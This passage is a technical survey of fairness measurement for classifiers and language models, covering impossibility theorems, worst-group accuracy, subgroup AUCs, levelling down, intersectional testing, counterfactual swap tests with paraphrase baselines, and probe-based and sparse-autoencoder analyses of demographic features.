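With base rates of 40% and 10%, $v$ must equal both $\tfrac{2}{3}(1-u)$ and $\tfrac{1}{9}(1-u)$. That is possible only if $u=1$ and $v=0$, which means the model predicts perfectly. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the conditions can hold approximately only if one of those two cases approximately holds.

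When base rates differ, no imperfect model can satisfy every criterion, so developers have to decide which errors matter most. For a filter that deletes comments, the false-positive gap seems more important than the precision gap, because wrong deletions harm the people who wrote the harmless comments. Precision matters more if a flag only sends a comment to a moderator, whose time is limited.

These proofs treat base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) instead models behaviour as a choice that responds to the classifier. With a comment filter, such responses could move the base rates further apart. If people stop writing harmless comments about being gay because the filter deletes them, a larger share of the remaining comments about gay people will be toxic.

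### Worst-group accuracy

Robustness researchers usually measure *worst-group accuracy*. They divide the data into cells, each combining a label with an attribute value, and report the lowest accuracy in any cell:

$$\min_{y,z} P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Y=y, Z=z)$$

Model A's worst-group accuracy is 60%, its accuracy on harmless comments that name the group.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) explains why the lowest figure is important. Suppose the proportions of the four cells change but the comments within each cell stay similar. The new average accuracy is a weighted average of the same four figures, so it can't fall below the smallest of them. If model A were used on a forum where nearly every comment was harmless and named the group, its accuracy would drop from 91.6% to about 60%. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a guaranteed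 minimum under this kind of distribution shift, but not if the comments within a cell change, for example because users adopt new slang.

A classifier can do much worse on its worst group than its average accuracy suggests. Sagawa and colleagues' standard classifier for hair colour in CelebA was 94.8% accurate on average but 41.1% accurate in the worst of the four groups formed by hair colour and gender. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, groups the comments in CivilComments by eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White) and two labels, which gives 16 overlapping groups. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), the lowest accuracy for any combination of identity and label was 44.0%, on harmless comments that mention Black people.

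Worst-group accuracy treats missed abuse and wrongful flags the same, and the cell with the lowest accuracy may not involve a protected group. If a developer cut model A's false-positive rate on comments that name the group to 5%, the worst cell would be toxic comments that don't name it, with 80% accuracy. The measure also depends only on the lowest accuracy, so model A scores the same as a filter that is right 60% of the time in every cell.

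Published worst-group accuracies aren't always comparable, because some fairness researchers form groups by attribute alone. Model A's worst-group accuracy would then be 74%, its accuracy on all comments that name the group, because its correct answers on the toxic ones partly offset its errors on the harmless ones.

### Comparing scores instead of decisions

The measures so far mostly need a threshold that turns a score into a decision, and changing the threshold can change the result. Borkan and colleagues therefore compare the scores themselves. They use the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Their three AUC measures differ in whether the toxic and harmless comments come from those that mention the group or from the "background", the comments that don't.

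| Measure | Toxic comment from | Harmless comment from | A low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | the model can't separate toxic from harmless within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | the background | the group | likely false positives for the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | the group | the background | likely false negatives for the group |

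If model A scored every flagged comment 1 and every other comment 0, and ties counted as half, its Subgroup AUC would be 0.775, its BPSN AUC 0.70 and its BNSP AUC 0.95. The low BPSN AUC is a correct sign that wrongful flags are the main problem. These values wouldn't change if toxic comments became more or less common, as long as the scores within each cell stayed the same.

Borkan and colleagues applied the measures to two versions of Perspective API, using template sentences. In the first version, the BPSN AUC was 0.57 for "gay" and 0.43 for "homosexual". The second figure means that a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" usually scored higher than a toxic sentence about some other group. Yet the Subgroup AUC was 0.98 for both words, so the model separated toxic from harmless sentences very well when both contained the same word. A test confined to sentences about gay people would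 therefore have missed the problem. A later version, trained with additional harmless examples, had a BPSN AUC of 0.84 for "gay" and 0.91 for "homosexual". On real comments, the improvement appeared mainly in those under 100 characters, which the extra training data had targeted.

An AUC detects only pairs in the wrong order. Suppose harmless comments score 0.3 if they name the group and 0.1 otherwise, while every toxic comment scores above 0.8. All three AUCs equal 1, but a site that deletes everything above 0.2 will delete every harmless comment that names the group. For such cases Borkan and colleagues add the *Average Equality Gap*, which compares comments with the same label. For harmless comments it is

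$$\text{Negative AEG} = \tfrac{1}{2} - P\big(s(x^-) > s(x_g^-)\big)$$

where $s$ is the score, $x^-$ a harmless background comment and $x_g^-$ a harmless comment that names the group. The gap is 0 when neither tends to score higher, and 0.5 when the comment that names the group always does. For "bisexual", the first version of Perspective had a BPSN AUC of 0.97, which looks fine, but a negative gap of 0.35.

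In one of Borkan and colleagues' simulations, the group's scores had the same average as the background's but were more spread out, and none of the five measures detected the difference. At some thresholds, the wider spread would still cause more errors for the group.

### Levelling down

Suppose a developer can replace model A with one of two other filters. Model B is right 60% of the time in all four cells. Model C is right 80% of the time on harmless comments that name the group and 95% of the time on everything else.

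| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 91.6% | 60% | 94.1% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Gap in flag rates (demographic parity) | 49.5 points | 6 points | 36 points |
| Gap in false-positive rates | 35 points | 0 | 15 points |
| Gap in true-positive rates | 15 points | 0 | 0 |
| Precision, group / other comments | 61% / 64% | 50% / 14% | 76% / 68% |

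Model B satisfies equalized odds perfectly and comes closest to demographic parity. Model A comes closest to predictive parity. Model C has the highest worst-group accuracy and is the best filter, because it beats model B and at least matches model A in every cell. A developer who chose by equalized odds alone would nevertheless pick model B, which would still wrongly flag 240 harmless comments that name the group, as many as before. The gap would close only because the filter would flag 3,240 other harmless comments instead of 405.

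*Levelling down* means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping anyone. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that common fairness methods encourage it. The term comes from an old objection to strict egalitarianism, the view that only equality matters. A strict egalitarian would have to welcome abolishing public housing if that removed an inequality in who gets it. Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they can say that a levelled-down model is more equal, and so better in one respect, and still reject it. The objection doesn't apply when applicants compete for a fixed number of jobs, because lowering one group's scores helps the others. That change has to be judged by who gains and who loses.

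Mittelstadt and colleagues explain the mechanism with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developers can relabel borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point further relabelling would reduce accuracy too much, and a gap may remain. The developers can then close it only by relabelling borderline white patients as low risk, which misses some of their cancers and doesn't help Black patients. A method that maximises accuracy while enforcing equality tends to make both changes, because changing borderline predictions reduces accuracy only slightly in either group.

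Enforcing equality would also make model A a much worse filter. Hardt and colleagues' method leaves the trained model unchanged and randomly changes some of its decisions, at different rates for each group, until the error rates match. Model A could cancel 9% of its flags on comments that name the group and flag 33% of the other comments it had let through. Both sets would then have a true-positive rate of 87% and a false-positive rate of 36%. This would spare 21 harmless comments that name the group and wrongly flag about 2,550 more that don't. The most accurate filter this method can produce from model A's decisions flags nothing. It would be right 87% of the time, because 87% of the comments are harmless. Working from scores instead of yes-or-no decisions can give better results, but a filter that flags nothing always satisfies equalized odds.

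Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in trained image classifiers. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, they report that fairness methods generally narrowed gaps by reducing accuracy for every group, including the worst-off. They attribute this to large models fitting their training data almost perfectly, which leaves no gap there for a fairness penalty to correct. The gap appears only on new data, and anything that makes the model worse overall can narrow it, because the better-served group has more accuracy to lose. This could happen with text classifiers too. Sagawa and colleagues' BERT model was 99.9% accurate on the worst group in its training data, but only 65.7% accurate on the worst group in its test data.

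Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found a similar pattern in models that predict outcomes such as income from US census data. Setting different thresholds for each group to approach equalized odds lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and in the worst-off combination of race and sex. Tomar concludes that the method harmed everyone instead of shifting errors onto one subgroup. An auditor might well have caught this, since accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the original model's in only 1.7% of the cases where the method narrowed a race or sex gap.

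A company can also level down while complying with a legal settlement. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta adopted to reduce demographic differences in who sees certain ads. Meta can meet the settlement's targets by showing the ads to fewer people. In tests with real ads, the system raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

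Mittelstadt and colleagues still consider gaps useful for diagnosis. They object to choosing models by the gap alone, and to reports that give only the gap, because readers can't then tell which groups gained or lost. Their alternative is a minimum rate for every group, such as a rule that at least 80% of harmless comments must get through. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018), in *Proxy Fairness*, describe another safeguard, which compares a new model with the current one in each group $g$:

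$$P(\hat{Y}_{\text{new}} = Y \mid g) \ge P(\hat{Y}_{\text{current}} = Y \mid g)$$

Model B fails this test because its accuracy on comments that name the group would fall from 74% to 60%. Model C passes, with 86% accuracy on those comments and 95% on the rest.

The gap still matters even with a minimum rate. Model C still flags harmless comments four times as often when they name the group, and the people who wrote them could reasonably ask why. Reporting the error rates for each group would show both that model C is an improvement and that it still treats this group worse.

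### Small and overlapping groups

Real filters affect many groups, and a single summary figure can hide a large gap for one of them. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 40% of harmless comments that name one of eight groups, but 5% of those that name any of the other seven and 5% of those in the background. The average gap from the background is only 4.4 points. Czarnowska and colleagues therefore recommend keeping each group's results separate when the aim is to understand who is affected. The choice of background also changes the result. Model A's false-positive gap is 35 points measured against comments that don't name the group, but about 33 points against all comments.

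Checking each attribute separately can miss disparities between groups defined by more than one attribute. Suppose model C's 600 harmless comments that name a group are evenly divided among comments about Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The filter flags 40% of those about Black women and white men and none of the others. Its false-positive rate is then 20% for comments about Black people, white people, women and men, so separate reports on race and sex would both show no disparity. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) takes its name from this problem, by analogy with drawing electoral districts to favour a party.

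Looking for such subgroups is difficult because there are so many. The eight identities in WILDS can occur in 256 combinations, or 512 once each combination is split by label. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* proves that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is as hard computationally as finding a rule that uses group membership to predict the model's decisions better than chance. No fast method is likely to work in every case, but *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that ordinary learning algorithms often do well in practice. It also describes experiments in which common fairness methods met their requirements for single attributes but often violated them for combinations of attributes.

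Many of the combinations contain very few comments. With 600 harmless comments, a measured false-positive rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. With 25 comments, the margin is about 19 points. Taking the minimum over many small groups makes the problem worse, because the more groups there are, the more likely it is that at least one scores low by chance. Suppose a filter's true accuracy is 80% for each of 20 groups, and a tester has 25 comments from each. The chance that at least one group's measured accuracy is 64% or less is about 62%.

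In Tomar's tests on the census data, the worst-off combination of race and sex changed 58% of the time when the standard model was rerun with a different random seed, which also changed the sampled data. A finding that one group is worst off is therefore weak evidence unless it holds across repeated tests.

Statisticians recommend reporting a confidence interval with every gap, and *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) counts a disparity only when it is large enough to distinguish from sampling noise. But *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that the bootstrap, a common method of estimating uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, is unreliable when a group's sample is extremely small.

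Another option is to leave out small groups. Tomar excludes those with fewer than 25 people in the test data, and *meval* (2025), a software toolkit for analysing model performance, lets users set their own minimum. This prevents false alarms, but then nobody checks how the model treats people in those groups. The WILDS identities have a similar drawback. They put all LGBTQ people in one category and leave out disability, although the original CivilComments annotations covered both in more detail. To test the missing groups, a developer has to collect more comments about them or write new ones, as Dixon and colleagues did with their templates.

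## Measures of reliance on a demographic cue

Comparing groups can show that a filter wrongly flags a larger share of the harmless comments about one group than about another, but not whether the filter is reacting to the group's name or to something else those comments have in common, such as anger at how people treat the group. A *swap test* checks this by changing only the group's name in each comment and running the filter again.

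### How a swap test works

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, apply this test to toxicity classifiers. They replace identity terms in comments with others from a list of 50 and compare the classifier's scores for the two versions. One classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%.

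If $f(x)$ is the score for comment $x$, and $x'$ is an edited version of it, they call the classifier *counterfactually fair* when

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon$$

for every comment and every edit, where $\epsilon$ is the largest difference the tester will tolerate. They also report an average. For each comment they take the mean of $|f(x) - f(x')|$ over all its edited versions, and then the mean over all comments that contain an identity term. For the two sentences above, the difference is 0.96.

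When a model gives a decision instead of a score, testers usually report the *flip rate*, the share of inputs whose answer changes after the edit:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_i) \neq \hat{y}(x_i')\big]$$

Neither figure shows which group the filter treats worse. Suppose a tester swaps "gay" for "straight" in 1,000 harmless comments and the filter changes its decision on 80 of them, a flip rate of 8%. If it flags only the "gay" version in 40 cases and only the "straight" version in the other 40, neither group is worse off overall. If it flags only the "gay" version in all 80, the false-positive rate is 8 percentage points higher for comments about gay people. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to average the signed differences between the two versions.

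A swap test and a comparison of groups can also give different results, although they coincide under certain assumptions about how the data arose. Garg and colleagues describe a classifier that labels every real comment correctly, and so satisfies equalized odds, but makes mistakes on the edited ones. This can happen if people write about two groups in different contexts, so that the edited comments resemble nothing in the data. Conversely, a classifier could give the same answer for both comments in every pair and still be right only in the contexts where one of the groups usually appears.

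Some swaps should change the answer. "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight", because people use "gay" as an insult but not "straight". Garg and colleagues call such pairs *asymmetric* and warn that demanding equal scores for them could hurt the more vulnerable group. As with the legal and religious questions whose right answers differ between groups, someone has to decide beforehand which pairs should match. Garg and colleagues simplify this decision by concentrating on comments that human raters called harmless. They hypothesize that a harmless comment usually stays harmless when the group changes, whereas an attack based on a stereotype may make no sense when aimed at another group. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but concentrating on harmless comments leaves the treatment of real abuse largely untested.

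Replacing single words also produces some odd sentences. Changing the group in "Christians go to church" gives "Jews go to church", and a model's output might change because of the mismatch instead of the religion. To avoid this, a tester would have to change "church" as well.

### Every edit is also a rewording

Testers now use the same method on chat models, whose replies may be several paragraphs long. Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, present a framework that generates pairs of realistic prompts differing only in a sensitive attribute and measures how similar the two replies are in meaning. The model fails if the similarity falls below a set threshold. They write that comparing pairs detects disparities "directly attributable" to the attribute.

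In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue that a swap test can't support that conclusion by itself. Changing "male" to "female" in a patient's notes changes both the patient's sex and the wording of the prompt, and language models often answer differently when a prompt is reworded, even if its meaning stays the same. In causal inference, the edit is a *compound treatment* because it combines the attribute with a particular way of expressing it. A tester could also convey the patient's sex through pronouns or a first name. If these affect the answer differently, "the effect of the patient's sex" has no single value.

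Their solution is to compare the swap with a harmless edit of about the same size:

1. Measure what share of the prompt's tokens the demographic swap changes.
2. Have another language model reword the original prompt, changing a similar share of tokens and keeping the meaning.
3. Run the tested model on the original, the swapped version and the reworded version.
4. Test whether the swap changes the output more than the rewording does.

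In one case, swapping the patient's sex changed a single token, so the rewording also changed just one, turning a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache". Matching the size of the two edits is important because larger edits can flip more answers. When Yang and colleagues asked a small Llama model whether patients could look after themselves at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of its answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%.

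They tried the method on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, after removing those in which the patient's sex was clinically relevant. Swapping the sex changed 14.9% of the answers of a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters, and rewording one sentence changed 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions and is well within what chance could produce ($p = 0.27$), so the 14.9% figure alone would overstate the evidence of gender bias.

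In a larger model, with 70 billion parameters, the swap changed 7.4% of answers and the rewording 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference ($p = 0.038$). The larger model was about half as sensitive to edits of any kind, but the evidence that it reacted to sex in particular was stronger. We therefore can't conclude from the smaller model that the patient's sex doesn't matter.

Yang and colleagues also reanalysed MedPerturb, a set of medical cases whose creators had reported that gender and writing style influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. Two Llama 3.1 models answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 100 cases: whether the patient could manage at home, should see a doctor, and needed tests or a referral. The researchers swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added expressions of uncertainty or added "colorful" language such as exclamations.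 They measured the effect in five ways, which gave 120 comparisons with the paraphrase baseline. Only five were significant, all for colorful language with the smaller model and none for changes to gender.

This is good evidence against a large gender effect in these models, but only weak evidence against a small one. With 100 cases, one percentage point is a single patient, so an effect like the 1.4 points in the MedQA experiment could easily be missed, especially since the researchers used a strict threshold to account for the number of comparisons. They also point out that paraphrasing a medical case may accidentally change its meaning, which would inflate the baseline and hide real effects. The method does detect strong effects. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the answer flipped 87% of the time for the smaller model and 96% for the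 larger.

### Why the flip rate misses small biases

Suppose swapping an applicant's sex lowers the probability that a model answers "yes" from 95% to 85%. The answer is still "yes", so the flip rate doesn't include this change, though it would include a much smaller drop from 51% to 49%.

A measure of *per-sample divergence* avoids this by comparing the model's probabilities for each prompt. Yang and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities of the possible answers before and after the edit, and $M$ is their average, then

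$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \| Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}$$

The divergence is 0 when the edit changes nothing and 1 when the two sets of probabilities don't overlap. For the fall from 95% to 85%, it is about 0.02. In simulations with effects of known size, the divergence detected moderate effects almost every time, while the flip rate usually missed them. Its advantage was greatest when nearly all the answers were the same. On one of the medical questions, the smaller Llama model said "yes" in 99 of 100 cases, so hardly any answer was close enough to the boundary to flip.

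Divergence still has no direction, so it can't show whether an edit helps or hurts. For that, Yang and colleagues use regression. They took biographies of professors and nurses from the *Bias in Bios* collection, asked two Qwen3 models which profession each person had, and recorded the *log-odds* of "professor", which is the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "nurse". Let $d_i = +1$ if the edit made the subject of biography $i$ female and $-1$ if it made the subject male. Let $\Delta_i$ be the log-odds for the swapped biography minus the log-odds for the paraphrase. The model is

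$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

and the least-squares estimate of $\beta$ is simply the average of $d_i\Delta_i$. The reaction to a change of wording, $\varepsilon_i$, should raise the log-odds about as often as it lowers them, so over thousands of biographies it mostly cancels out. A bias always pushes the same way, so it remains.

Across 4,472 biographies, the estimate was about −0.5 for both models, meaning that making the subject female multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. That would lower the probability from 50% to 38% for a biography on which the model was undecided, but very few biographies were that close. The log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so a shift of half a unit rarely changed the answer. For the larger model, the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the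 smaller model's flip rate no longer differed significantly from the baseline, but the regression result was still highly significant.

The bias is therefore certain but small, at least in this task. Half a unit is no more than a thirtieth of the usual spread between biographies, so it would barely move anyone up or down a ranked list. The same shift would matter more in a task where the model often scores the options almost equally, such as choosing between two similar applicants.

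The difference between size and direction also weakens one of the paper's negative findings. Yang and colleagues retested DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decisions about people whose race, gender and age appear in the prompt. For the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, but none of the 14 demographic changes, including this one, exceeded the paraphrase baseline. These tests measured only the size of the change. Yang and colleagues left out the regression because it applies less directly when each group is compared with a single reference profile, a white man of 60. But a paraphrase could raise the log-odds in half of the decisions and lower them in the other half, producing changes as large as those from race without favouring anyone. The result therefore doesn't rule out a consistent preference by race. Comparing the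 average signed shifts would be a better test.

These finer measures require the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide and which mean little when the output is long prose, so many audits still report flip rates.

### Two audits from 2026

Contact centres have started using language models to grade employees' calls, and the grades can affect pay and promotion. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, gave 18 models 3,000 transcripts of real calls and asked yes-or-no questions such as whether the employee had greeted the customer. They then changed details that shouldn't affect the answers. Changing the employee's gender flipped 6.78% of answers on average. Changing the name to suggest a different ethnicity flipped 6.02%, and adding a few words typical of that ethnicity, such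 as "Gracias" for a Hispanic employee, raised this to 9.71%.

The audit also included repeated runs of the unedited transcripts with the same prompt, to control for randomness in a model's word choice. Averaged over all 13 kinds of edit, Claude 4 Sonnet's flip rate was 5.41%, compared with 1.33% for the unedited transcripts. DeepSeek-R1's was 10.88%, but 9.00% of its answers changed without any edit, so most of its apparent unfairness was random variation.

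Mayilvaghanan and colleagues conclude that the remaining differences are fairness violations. Their baseline doesn't support that, because it reruns the same transcript without changing the wording. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same answer on every rerun, so its baseline was zero, and even one flip caused by a harmless synonym would have exceeded it. Yang and colleagues used both a rerun baseline and a paraphrase baseline on the MedPerturb cases. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 exceeded the rerun baseline, but only 2 of those 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline. The two tests use different statistics, which may account for part of the drop.

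Some of the contact-centre audit's edits changed only the employee's manner of speaking, and these can serve as a rough substitute for the missing baseline. Varying the politeness flipped 6.93% of answers and varying the formality flipped 7.07%, both slightly more than changing the gender did. These edits weren't matched to the gender swap in length, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little reason to think that the models were reacting to gender in particular. The higher figure for ethnicity with added phrases is also ambiguous, because those edits changed more of the text. One of the audit's examples of a gender swap also changes the employee's apparent ethnicity, since it replaces "Michael" with "Priya".

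In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) tested six models on 150 MedQA questions. They put a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of each question, using six combinations of race and sex, and compared the answers with those to the original question. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). The reported rates for individual models range from 16.0% to 59.3% and average 36%, which is hard to reconcile with the overall 20.3%, since each model had the same number of comparisons.

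More seriously, Purkayastha and colleagues report neither a rerun nor a paraphrase baseline, even though the models answered with some randomness. The added phrase also contradicts some cases. One prompt introduces the patient as a 45-year-old white male and, in the same sentence, as a 25-year-old woman. A changed answer to that prompt may come from the contradiction rather than the demographic cue. Adding "A 45-year-old patient presents with" to every case would have shown how much of the change came from the added wording rather than from race or sex. Purkayastha and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test and say that a changed answer isn't automatically unfair, and the design supports no stronger conclusion.

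| Test | Answers changed by the demographic edit | Baseline | Answers changed in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, smaller model | 14.9% | Paraphrase of equal size | 14.1% |
| Yang and colleagues, larger model | 7.4% | Paraphrase of equal size | 6.0% |
| Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.41% (all 13 kinds of edit) | Same prompt again | 1.33% |
| Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | 10.88% (all 13 kinds of edit) | Same prompt again | 9.00% |
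| Purkayastha and colleagues, six models | 20.3% | None | Not reported |

The clinical audit has the highest flip rate in the table and the weakest evidence that demographics caused it.

### When a model is unstable for everyone

A patient might find little comfort in this. If a model would have given him a different diagnosis had he been a woman, he has a complaint, even if its diagnoses of other patients also change for other reasons. Each exam question has one right answer, so at least one of the two diagnoses must be wrong.

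The patient is right that the model is unsafe, and an auditor who finds a 15% flip rate should report it whatever the baseline. But the patient's complaint is about arbitrariness rather than sex bias, because describing his pain as "fairly" instead of "somewhat" intense would have changed his diagnosis about as often as changing his stated sex. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Removing every reference to sex would do little for a model that reacts to any change of wording. Asking the model several versions of the same question and taking the most common answer would be more promising, and would help everyone.

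General instability can still harm a group if it affects that group more than others. Suppose rewording a question changes 20% of a model's answers to speakers of African American English and 10% of its answers to everyone else. Speakers of the dialect would then receive less reliable advice, even if the dialect didn't push the advice in any particular direction. A baseline averaged over all users would hide the difference, so auditors should measure the baseline separately for each group.

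Equal flip rates can also hide a one-sided effect. A gender swap and a paraphrase might each change 14% of diagnoses. The paraphrase might do so at random, while the swap replaces right answers with wrong ones only when the patient becomes a woman. Comparing accuracy on the male and female versions would reveal the problem without access to the model's probabilities.

### Can a tester change only race?

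Swap tests of race face a more basic objection. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that nobody can imagine a person with a different race and everything else the same. The title refers to a comedy sketch in which Murphy, who is Black, disguises himself as a white man, a joke that depends on treating race as a surface feature that a person can remove. Kohler-Hausmann holds that race is a social category, and that being Black in the United States partly consists in having a certain position in society and in how other people interpret one's name, speech and neighbourhood. On this view, a tester who holds all of these constant cannot change race separately.

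An experiment can't establish discrimination just by isolating the effect of race. Researchers who send out job applications under the names Lakisha and Emily must already know what those names mean to employers. They also need a view of why it's wrong to treat the applicants differently, which callback rates can't provide. Lily Hu raises the related question of what to hold constant when imagining a different person.

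Garg and colleagues reply that they change words in a text, not anyone's identity, so their intervention is well defined. This seems right, since anyone can replace "Black" with "white" in a comment and see what happens to the score. But it also means the test measures only the effect of a word, and a model that ignores the word "Black" may still treat Black people badly.

Another reply, from the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, is to treat race as a "bundle of sticks". Researchers can't change the whole bundle, but they can change one part at a time, such as a name or a dialect, and study its effect. This suits language models well, since they only have access to such cues. Different cues can have opposite effects. The 19 models Törnberg tested were more likely to call people hireable if they had Black names, but much less likely if they wrote in African American English. There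 is therefore no single answer to how much these models favour white applicants, which is close to what Kohler-Hausmann would predict.

Choosing cues also involves a judgment about the group. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues relied on an idea of how Indian people talk at work when they had Indian employees say "yaar", an informal word for a friend. Testers have to defend such choices themselves, because a statistical baseline can't justify them.

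Kohler-Hausmann's objection therefore weakens reassuring results more than worrying ones. If changing "straight" to "gay" raises a harmless sentence's toxicity score from 2% to 98%, the filter is faulty on any plausible theory of sexual orientation. If changing the word has no effect, the tester has ruled out only that cue, and the filter may still respond to others.

### Stereotypes inside the model

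Some researchers look for stereotypes in the model itself, before it has any task to perform. The best-known method is the *Word Embedding Association Test*, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017. It uses word embeddings. For a word $w$, a set $A$ of male words and a set $B$ of female words, the association is

$$s(w, A, B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

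where $\cos$ measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. A positive value means that $w$ is closer to the male words. The test compares the average for one set of words, such as those about careers, with the average for another, such as those about family.

A strong association does not necessarily mean that the model will make unfair decisions. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2021) made word embeddings more or less biased, built systems on top of them, and measured how unequally the systems performed. The tasks were detecting hate speech and working out whom a word such as "she" refers to, in English and Spanish. No correlation between bias in the embeddings and unequal performance held reliably across tasks and languages.

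Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) reached a similar result for widely used language models in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*. They found no correlation between measures of association and measures of how equally the models perform for different groups, and they argue that none should be expected. The two kinds of measure often concern different people. An association between "nurse" and "woman" concerns the people a text describes, while equal performance may concern the people who wrote it. A model could therefore have this association and still perform equally well on men's and women's writing, or it could lack the association and make more errors on text written in a particular dialect.

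That argument is weaker when the association and the decision concern the same person. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, had chat models match words with social groups and then make decisions about people from those groups. The word-matching results predicted the decisions better than associations between embeddings did. One likely reason is that the word-matching and decision tests both use the model's answers, whereas embeddings are numbers that the model may process further before it answers.

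Even then, an association is an unreliable guide to any particular decision. Most of the models in Törnberg's study, for example, rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined but were more willing to hire them. Association tests are still useful because a stereotype can itself be harmful when it appears in the output, but an auditor has to test a model's decisions to find out whether they are unfair.

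### Encoding an attribute and using it

Evidence that a model encodes someone's race or sex often comes from a *probe*, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal states. In *The Dialect Tax*, one such probe recognised African American English. A successful probe shows that the model encodes the dialect, but not that the model uses it to produce an answer.

A tiny model makes the difference clear. Suppose its internal state consists of two numbers, $h_1$ for how insulting a comment is and $h_2$ for the dialect, and its toxicity score is

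$$\text{score} = 1 \cdot h_1 + 0 \cdot h_2$$

A probe could read the dialect perfectly from $h_2$, yet the dialect has no effect on the score because the second weight is 0. If that weight were 0.3, the probe would do exactly as well, but the filter would penalise the dialect. Telling the two models apart requires changing $h_2$ and checking whether the score changes, which is a swap test performed inside the model.

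Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, ran such a test on Gemma-2-9B, Google's open language model. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's internal state into many separate features, a large share of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They told the model to label each item in lists of names and occupations with a race or a gender. Labelling names requires demographic knowledge, and the model matched the expected race 94.9% of the time and the expected gender 87.3%. Occupations such as "nurse" or "engineer" have no correct race or gender, so the model's labels for them reveal stereotypes.

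For each feature $f$, they estimated how much it contributed to the model's answer $y$:

$$\mathrm{IE}(f) = \log p(y \mid f) - \log p\big(y \mid \mathrm{do}(f = 0)\big)$$

The second term is the log-probability of the same answer with the feature set to zero. The researchers also ranked features by how closely each one's activity correlated with a demographic group. This method is simpler, but it may pick out features that only accompany the group, whereas the first ranking picks out features the model uses for its answer.

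Removing features from the first ranking reduced racial and gender stereotypes about occupations and left the model's ability to recognise names intact. This suggests that recognising a group and stereotyping it depend on partly separate mechanisms, so a model can encode someone's gender without using it to associate them with a job. But when the task was to label occupations with a level of education, removing those features made the answers more biased, and removing features from the second ranking worked better. The same feature may therefore have different effects in different tasks.

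The experiment's standard of fairness is also debatable. For race and gender, Shan and Mueller count any departure from equal shares as bias, so a model whose labels matched the real proportion of women in nursing would score as biased. And labelling a list of occupations is very different from deciding whom to hire. Testing whether the same features affect hiring would require removing them while the model judges real applications.

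## When fairness and robustness require the same thing

Swap tests and group comparisons measure how a filter treats current comments. Robustness researchers want to know whether it will still work when the comments change. Sometimes one requirement, equalized odds, serves both purposes. In other cases, the most robust model violates equalized odds or has to use the protected attribute explicitly. Which case applies depends on how the texts and their labels were produced.

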